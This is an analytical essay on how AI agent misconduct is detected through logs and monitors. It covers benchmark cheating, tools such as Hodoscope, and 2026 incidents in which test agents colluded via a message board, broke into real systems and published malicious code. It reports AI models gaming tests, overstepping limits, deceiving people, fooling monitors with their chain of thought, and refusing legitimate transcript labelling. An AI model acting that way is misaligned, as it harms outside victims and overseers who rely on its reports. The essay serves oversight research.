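| Benchmark | Behaviour flagged | Transcripts checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broke an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Checked its own work | 31 | 100% |
| TAU-bench | Broke an instruction | 36 | 94% |

These are good results, but none of them covers shortcuts or cheating, which matter most for oversight. Even 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 9 percent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, not how many cases Docent missed, because that would have meant reading many long transcripts that Docent had not flagged.

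### When half the tasks are faulty

Kirgis and colleagues re-examined TAU-bench Airline with 13 models and a different agent program. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable models did relatively worse, which would be unusual for a sound task. Two language models then read the transcripts alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and people checked each task.

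Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy failed. For instance, one task required the agent to cancel a booking when the policy forbade it. Another eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The score in this study was the share of tasks that an agent gets right five times out of five. Without the faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Most of this is simple arithmetic, because dropping half the tasks doubles the score if no agent ever passes the dropped ones. If *x* is the average score on the faulty tasks, then

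*(40.0 + x) ÷ 2 = 20.8, so x = 1.6 percent*

The result therefore depends on whether the 25 tasks were faulty or just hard. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that check only after they had finished, so the overlap is good evidence that most of the 25 tasks were faulty.

The language models did worse than the Amazon team at distinguishing faulty tasks from sound ones. The human checkers agreed that 23 of the 35 tasks GPT-5 flagged were faulty, as were 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Each model missed only one or two faulty tasks, but a researcher who relied on one model alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks with GPT-5 or 9 with Claude.

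One objection to reading logs with language models is that the models make mistakes too, so somebody has to check the checker, and so on. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent reader. They also argue that an imperfect reading provides information that a score can't, and costs less than running more tests. Some of them work at Transluce, which makes Docent, so they have an interest in the answer.

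The reply is reasonable, but in their own study the models weren't accurate enough to work alone. People could correct the models' mistakes because there were only 50 tasks, but with millions of transcripts, people can check only a sample.

### From an odd transcript to a validated search

Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for analyzing agent logs. Researchers decide what they want to know, put the logs in a database, explore them, narrow the question, build an automated monitor, validate it and use the results. People do the first reading, choose the sample, define what to search for and label the transcripts used for validation.

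For the first reading, Dubois and colleagues suggest a mix of short and long transcripts, along with any whose score looks odd, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps or failures on easy tasks by models that solved hard ones. Including some random transcripts also helps, because a reader who picks only the odd ones will find mostly what they already suspected.

Suppose a company has 2,000 transcripts of coding jobs, and the agent passed the tests in 1,200 of them. An engineer reads some of the quickest successes and comes across the billing job with its altered test. To find out how often this happens, the engineer searches for every edit to a test file and gets 700 transcripts, most of them harmless. The engineer then writes a narrower definition: the agent changed the expected result of an existing test, nobody had asked for the change, and the final report doesn't mention it.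 A language model applies this definition to all 2,000 transcripts and flags 60. The engineer reads those 60 and finds that 48 were flagged correctly, so precision is 80 percent.

To estimate what the search missed, the engineer also reads 200 of the 1,940 unflagged transcripts, picked at random. In two of them, the agent deleted a failing test. Two in 200 is 1 percent, which suggests about 19 such cases among the 1,940. The search therefore found roughly 48 of 67 cases of tampering, or 72 percent. With only two misses in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 41 to 95 percent.

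The two misses also expose a gap in the definition, which covers changed tests but not deleted ones. The engineer adds deleted and disabled tests and runs the search again. It now flags 75 transcripts, 63 of them correctly. The engineer then reads another 200 unflagged transcripts, all new because the old sample helped shape the definition. None contains tampering. By the rule of three, up to 1.5 percent of the 1,925 unflagged transcripts, or about 29, could still contain it. If all 63 known cases had been counted as passes, recounting them as failures lowers the pass rate from 60 to 57 percent.

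Dubois and colleagues used a similar process to find refusals in a hacking benchmark, after a search for words such as "sorry" missed too many. They defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model classify whole transcripts. At first the model sometimes tried to continue the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions. It then agreed with a researcher's labels on 99 percent of 400 samples. While checking these results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so they added this to the definition of an indirect refusal. They tested the revised monitor on the same validation set, although new transcripts would have been a fairer test.

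### Cheating in the British tests

AISI searched its own cybersecurity tests for cheating and found attempts by every model it examined, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). The tests require a model to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while following rules about what it may do. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it breaks these rules or goes beyond the scope of the task, even if the model did not mean to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models and gives a cheating rate of 14.1 percent for one of them, GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

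AISI used a language model to identify the cheating. The model read the reasoning and actions in each run and labelled both the run and the individual actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. They probably are, but AISI does not report how many false positives remained, and these would inflate the rates. The estimate of what the monitor missed also covers only the kinds of cheating that people had already found. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected them, but this is less reassuring about new kinds of cheating than about known ones.

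When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The record of actions was essential because an overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed many cases of cheating.

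In an earlier search, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found solutions that succeeded through cheating in at least 0.3 percent of its logs on one hacking benchmark and 0.1 percent on a coding benchmark. Several language models reviewed each transcript, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and cited the messages that supported their verdict. These figures are much lower than AISI's, but CAISI tested older models and counted only successful cheating, while AISI counted attempts.

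### Who notices a new kind of cheating

One might conclude that people should notice and describe new kinds of behaviour, and software should then count them in more transcripts than anyone could read.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that some agents in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, ran a command that lists a program's past changes and copied the official repair from the list. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action, it labelled the command "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick. Programmers do use this command every day, and using it is cheating only if the list contains the answer.

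Describing the behaviour to a monitor doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues gave four language models six examples of cheating to look for. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36 to 44 percent, but the rate for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86 to 58 percent. The examples may have led GPT-5.4-mini to look for those patterns and neglect others. A team that adds examples to a validated search should therefore validate it again.

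Their own tool, Hodoscope, is a test of whether software can find something that nobody has described. A language model first summarises each action in a few words, leaving out details such as file names. The software then places the summaries on a map so that similar actions are close together, and it compares groups of runs, such as one model's runs with those of other models. For each point on the map it calculates

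*difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions*

A person then looks at actions from the areas where the difference is largest. The software measures only what one group does more than the others, and has no definition of misconduct.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a program, the map highlighted a cluster of commands that MiniMax-M2.5 had used to read the program's history. A person looked at a few of the commands and saw that the model was copying the removed code. Nobody had known the history was available. After the maintainers fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and its runs took almost four times as long.

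Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks, and a 12.5-point drop is only two tasks. Some of those drops could be chance. The five-task drop for MiniMax-M2.5 is more convincing, especially given the longer running time.

The method will find little difference between models if they all cheat in the same way. It may also miss a trick that occurs in a single run, since one run may not form a visible cluster, and it would probably miss ten bad transcripts in a million.

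In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (2026), Stein, Brown and colleagues present software that takes a general description of what counts as a violation, groups similar transcripts, and has a language-model agent investigate the groups that look suspicious. They used it on 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It found that instruction files supplied with the entry contained the exact answers to two tasks, so the entry's developers had cheated, not the model. Stein and colleagues confirmed this by hand, then replaced the results of all runs that referred to these files with results from the next-best entry that used the same model. The score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 percent, and the entry dropped from first place to fourteenth. The correction may be too large, since the files clearly gave away the answers to only two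 tasks.

Here someone had asked the software to look for cheating, but not specifically for answers in instruction files. The TAU-bench leak is harder to classify because the rubric that Kapoor and colleagues published mentions leaked answers, but they may have added that mention after they discovered the leak.

The proposed division of labour is too strict, because software can bring a new kind of behaviour to people's attention. In the Commit0 and Terminal-Bench cases, people still confirmed that the behaviour was cheating. That judgment can depend on rules that a transcript doesn't contain. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, allows agents to read a program's history up to the version they have to repair, but not later changes. It penalises an agent that writes code it remembers from the official repair, but not one that only speculates about what the repair looked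 like. The language models that apply these rules also have an "other" category for exploits that nobody listed. Another team could reasonably set different rules and count more or less cheating in the same transcripts.

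## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Most of the cheating in those benchmarks only inflated scores. But in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their hacking tests had attacked real computers or tried to deceive real people. The agents had left plenty of records, and the incidents differed in how long those records went unread or were ignored, and in what eventually led someone to investigate.

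### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The trouble at OpenAI began during training. Many of its agents could not use the internet directly, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal server. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents were also using the server to get onto the internet.

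Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The report doesn't explain how the team noticed this or whom it told. The message board stayed in use. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, adds that on 11 June the company began training a new, highly persistent model with access to the same server. This model later did most of the damage. If OpenAI had closed the message board in the 16 days after the team saw it in use, the model would have had one less chance to learn to use it.

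By late June, agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that require turning a software flaw into a working attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

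OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. Perhaps an agent scanning a network in a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. The staff also seem to have missed the most serious part, because agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before and the responders found evidence of this only in July.

They found it because the agents overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July and set off another alert the next day. This time the responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the server software on 6 July and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. According to Willison, OpenAI also deleted the agents' messages. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that there was a message board, or why communication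 between agents mattered, though the responders of 27 June had known about the board for eight days.

OpenAI had treated the episode as a software flaw. It fixed the flaw, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for help outside them. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

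Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved came from later runs, and the model behind most of them had trained while the first message board was open. A broader investigation might have prevented it, since OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. The company concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

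### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face collects security telemetry and uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system flagged the attack by connecting several signals. An automated monitor therefore detected the intrusion first.

It did not bring people in quickly, however. Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline on 27 July, and two summaries agree that nobody got an urgent alert. TryHackMe's *The Agent That Went Rogue*, a training exercise based on the incident, explains that the system connected the signals but did not raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team, which delayed the response. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also reports that the priority stayed too low, but says the signals were never connected during the attack,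 which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's own disclosure.

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

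Hugging Face needed more than its own telemetry to work out what had happened. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that during the response it recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these logs with its own and had AI agents reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. noze adds that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The rest were also in the logs, but investigators had to work out how to decode the traffic to find them.

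The records were less useful for determining motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which could draw on the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked.

### Two halves of one incident

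For several days, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. During that time, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a server but had not discovered that they had attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day (Willison's timeline puts this under 16 July), OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company made the connection, presumably because neither had a reason to compare its records with the other's.

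The alert that led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says these attacks played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's central store and gained control of more machines. An agent had also solved its assigned task three minutes before the responders began.

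On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced the next day that its models were responsible.

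The link therefore depended on two sets of technical records and a conversation between the people who held them. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, there might have been no alert on 19 July. Hugging Face would probably still have identified the agents, because its records contained OpenAI's server name, but it might have taken longer.

### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day, when it saw that Claude might have reached the internet in some of them. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest dating from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

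In each case the model was, according to its instructions, in a simulation with no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

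Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's automated security removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The removal did not alert Anthropic, which learned of the package only when it searched its own transcripts.

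People could hardly have found these incidents by reading alone. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, about one in 23,500, so someone reading at random would have needed to get through roughly 55,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. Each bad run also lasted many hours.

Anthropic instead used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides what to open and where to look next, because it had so many transcripts to review and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic identified a set of transcripts that this search had left out. The set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for an outside inspection thus led to a discovery before the inspectors had read those files, although Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a program noticed the gap.

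In the January run, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, determined that it could not finish, and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system. The failed attempts were an obvious warning, and a simple rule that flagged them might have led somebody to the run seven months earlier.

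Anthropic then ran a wider scan of 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Besides hacking tests, the scan covered training runs, other evaluations and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. The result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, so the scan would have missed an agent that did damage without going online.

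### What the model believed

Once found, the transcripts still had to be interpreted. Anthropic's post of 30 July described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave well. It explained that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. This was a natural reading, since Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

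By early September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had reached its first interpretation within a week, under pressure to disclose, and had since run experiments on the transcripts.

In one experiment, the researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of the time. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but it usually didn't during its task.

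The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By action 250, out of almost 1,900, the share had fallen to about 15 percent, and it was close to zero when the package went online. The share fell even though the model was receiving more and more evidence that the internet was real.

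A third experiment tested whether the model's professed belief was causing its behaviour. The researchers reran the model from just before it committed to acting, adding signs that it was on the real internet. The share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. If the model had gone ahead only because of an honest mistake, correcting the mistake should have made more of a difference.

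The first reading had some support, though. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 percent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model's beliefs seem to have influenced its actions somewhat, but it took unmistakable evidence to change them.

The research model's decision to stop was also less encouraging than it first seemed. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time, so the original decision may have been luck.

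The models' answers to direct questions depended on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of samples that it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who had given it permission, and whether the permission covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

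Anthropic now describes Mythos 5 as having reasoned in a biased way, picking the interpretation that let it continue. It found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest, though its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to have a belief. Between July and September, the account of what the models did changed little, but the explanation of why they did it changed a great deal, because the first explanation was based on reading the chain of thought and the second was also based on testing it.

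### Three days and one hour at AISI

AISI was much quicker. It was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test systems through an anonymity network, which hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Over the following hours and days, software scanned all the transcripts and experts analysed them by hand. They counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test,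 in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The misconduct had begun on 25 July and continued for about three days before the alert. AISI had built no real-time monitoring for the test, and the alert came from its general security system. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

Someone outside AISI may have noticed first. The maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code despite pressure from the agent's fake accounts. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. AISI doesn't say whether the maintainer refused before or after the alert, but the refusal did not lead AISI to the agent. The maintainer could judge that the code was bad without knowing that the contributor was an AI model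 in a government test.

AISI also had a warning that the other two organisations had lacked, because OpenAI had announced its incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. AISI writes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable.

### Where the time went

The table lists the main delays and sorts them by whether information was missing, misread or overlooked, or not acted on.

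| Incident | Delay | What ended it | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May to 27 June | Security alert | Probably not acted on |
| OpenAI | 27 June to 5 July | Server outage and alert | Not acted on |
| OpenAI | 5 to 19 July | Security alert | Misread |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Security team's response | Not acted on in time |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 16 to 20 July | Contact between the companies | Missing: each lacked the other's records |
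| Anthropic, first three incidents | April to 24 July | Agentic search after OpenAI's announcement | Overlooked |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January to August | Assembling files for METR | Overlooked |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | Traffic alert | Overlooked |

Some of these labels are judgment calls. The team that saw the message board in May may not have understood what it was seeing, in which case the first delay belongs under "misread". The staff who let the run continue on 27 June understood part of what was happening, but apparently not that the agents controlled the server.

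Missing records explain only one of the delays, the four days when OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence. Even then the information existed, much as the CIA had information about Nawaf al-Hazmi that the FBI lacked. These incidents differ from the case of an army that can't intercept its opponent's communications because the opponent has no radio.

Anthropic's delays were the longest. They occurred because nobody had searched the existing transcripts for this kind of conduct. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

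More monitoring would have helped OpenAI less in June, when it already had an alert and a roughly correct explanation of it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but a page helps only if the recipient is willing to stop the run.

AISI and OpenAI each received an alert about traffic from a hacking test and traced it to the agents. AISI stopped everything within an hour, whereas OpenAI let its run continue. Stopping was easier for AISI because its reviewers had found an attack on a real outside project, and it had little to lose by ending a comparison of 122 runs. OpenAI was testing on a far larger scale, and in June its responders had seen misconduct only inside the company. But by then they knew that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages and using a server to reach other machines.

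Most of the alarms came from network and infrastructure telemetry, the records most like ELINT. The alerts at OpenAI were for scanning, a crashed server and unusual account activity, and the one at AISI was for outgoing data. The alerts showed that something was wrong and roughly where, but to find out what the agents were doing, people had to read transcripts or recovered logs, or ask each other.

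### Tasks that nobody could solve

A cheap cue went unused in these tests. When OpenAI looked back at ExploitGym, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A little arithmetic gives the strength of the cue:

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

On average, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

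The other incidents also involved blocked tasks. At Anthropic, the runs of Opus 4.7, the research model and the early Opus 4.6 all went wrong after the agent failed to reach its intended target or to find what it was looking for there. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs gave the agent the impression that it could not succeed without leaving the test. That was only part of the cause, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

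Kirgis and colleagues found faulty tasks in an airline benchmark by looking for those that almost every agent failed. Those tasks would also have been a sensible place to start looking for misconduct, since an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to try something else. But OpenAI saw this pattern only in hindsight, and a developer has to run a new test many times before it knows which tasks no agent can solve.

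### Incidents that nobody noticed

Somebody found and published each of these incidents, so they are limited evidence of how misconduct usually comes to light.

Suppose that agents cause 20 incidents, ten of which involve unusual network traffic. If companies discover 80 percent of those ten and 10 percent of the rest, the public will hear of nine incidents, eight of which involve unusual traffic. Almost 90 percent of misconduct will seem to involve unusual traffic, when the true share is half, and network alarms will seem to be the best way to find it. This difference in discovery rates may partly explain the prominence of traffic alerts at OpenAI and AISI.

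Anthropic's incidents are the best evidence that others remain hidden. Anthropic, Irregular and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them, and the incidents would probably have gone unnoticed for longer if OpenAI had not published. Developers that have never searched their transcripts as Anthropic did, or have not published the results, add nothing to the public count, so the lack of reports from them is not evidence that their agents behaved well.

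The records of even the known incidents are incomplete. METR notes that its data are missing a small fraction of the activity connected with the attack on Hugging Face. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

Quiet misconduct is also harder to recognise, even when someone looks. A break-in has a victim and leaves traces on another organisation's computers, which allowed OpenAI and Hugging Face to compare what they had found. The billing agent's altered test would have set off none of the alerts that exposed the agents at OpenAI and AISI.

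## Automated monitors in daily use at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both used automated monitors daily before the incidents of July 2026, but mainly on the coding agents that their own staff use. They gave much less attention to the hacking tests that went wrong.

### From log to alert

OpenAI's internal coding agents can access some company systems, read the code behind the company's safeguards and sometimes try to change it. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors them. Tarre (2026) reports the design and main figures in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

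When a session ends, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking checks the whole record (the instructions and the agent's replies, chain of thought, tool calls and their results) for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff to anything suspicious. A safety oversight team and a security incident team review the more serious cases and decide what to do. They see only the flagged sessions, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

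If the billing agent had worked at OpenAI, the reviewing model would have had everything it needed to catch the altered test. But a person would have looked at the session only if the model rated it as suspicious.

Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. The problems it found mostly involved agents that were too eager to finish a task. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to get around the restriction before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. After it rewrote them, similar cases became rarer but didn't stop.

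The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret, because OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor misses in ordinary use. The rule of three gives an upper limit only if the detection rate is known:

*highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ (number of sessions × detection rate)*

If the monitor catches 90 percent of serious cases, there could be about three in 20 million sessions. If it catches only 1 percent, there could be 300.

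One check on OpenAI's monitor comes from staff, who sometimes report worrying sessions themselves. The monitor had flagged every session they reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of such sessions would still have about a one in eighteen chance of flagging them all. Staff also report only what they notice, so their reports are little help in judging whether the monitor catches misconduct that looks like ordinary work.

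*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured several models' detection rates on agent transcripts that human reviewers at METR had already labelled. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tests and about 80 percent of the deliberate underperformance. Most of the underperformance was artificial, because researchers had told the agents to do badly and then edited those instructions out of the reasoning.

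A false positive rate of 5 percent would produce a million false alerts in 20 million sessions. OpenAI had about 1,000 moderate alerts, true and false together, so it must be far more selective about which cases it sends to people, and a stricter threshold misses more misconduct. Hall and Thompson's detection rates therefore can't be applied to OpenAI's monitor. They conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet good enough when nearly every case must be caught. Two of the newest models they tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

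### Runs outside the monitor

According to Tarre, less than 0.1 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's coding agents went unmonitored in March, mainly traffic from unusual or local set-ups. The figure excluded hacking tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all the training and other runs in which its models used tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were among those it had not monitored. A company can therefore monitor nearly all of one kind of work and none of another that may be more dangerous.

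Anthropic had a similar gap. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July were bad. If the company had sampled one run in ten, the chance of missing all six would have been 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, even if the monitor detected every bad run in the sample.

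Some agents went unmonitored for other reasons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models, lists among its topics a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A few such agents would hardly change a coverage figure that counts sessions. It would be better to give more weight to agents that can do more damage, for instance by reporting coverage separately for those with access to a company's most sensitive systems. Anthropic is now building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

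Both companies extended their monitoring after the July incidents. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking ability, and then extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools. Anthropic extended its offline monitoring, which reviews actions afterwards, to most other internal uses of its agents. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to monitor each run continuously and end it if the model exceeds the permitted scope. AISI had no such monitoring in July.

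OpenAI's newer system also works in stages. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect something, they pass the case to more capable software, which needs more computing and examines the tool calls, the available reasoning and the order of events. By October the system had four automated layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Human reviewers come after these layers. Even with this cueing, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, which gives a company under pressure a strong reason to leave some runs unmonitored.

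According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors of this kind are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, which often build them from their own internal models. This lets a company keep confidential transcripts in-house, but a monitor closely related to the agent may share its mistakes. The paper proposes requiring companies to show that their monitors cover every internal use, would detect a serious case, and can themselves be trusted. OpenAI's March figures address only the first of these, and only for coding agents.

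### Replaying the incidents

Both companies later ran monitors on the transcripts of their own incidents, or on parts of them. Anthropic tested four kinds, mainly on the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Hacking filters from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Filters that review an agent's actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
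| New offline monitors that read the chain of thought | Missed Mythos 5 but caught the others |

In the last and most informative result, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought, and the offline monitor accepted this and concluded that no real people were being harmed.

Chain of thought usually helps an overseer, but here it made the monitor worse. METR had the same problem when it used AI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson note METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Intelligence analysts also risk adopting an opponent's beliefs, but they at least know they are reading an opponent's messages.

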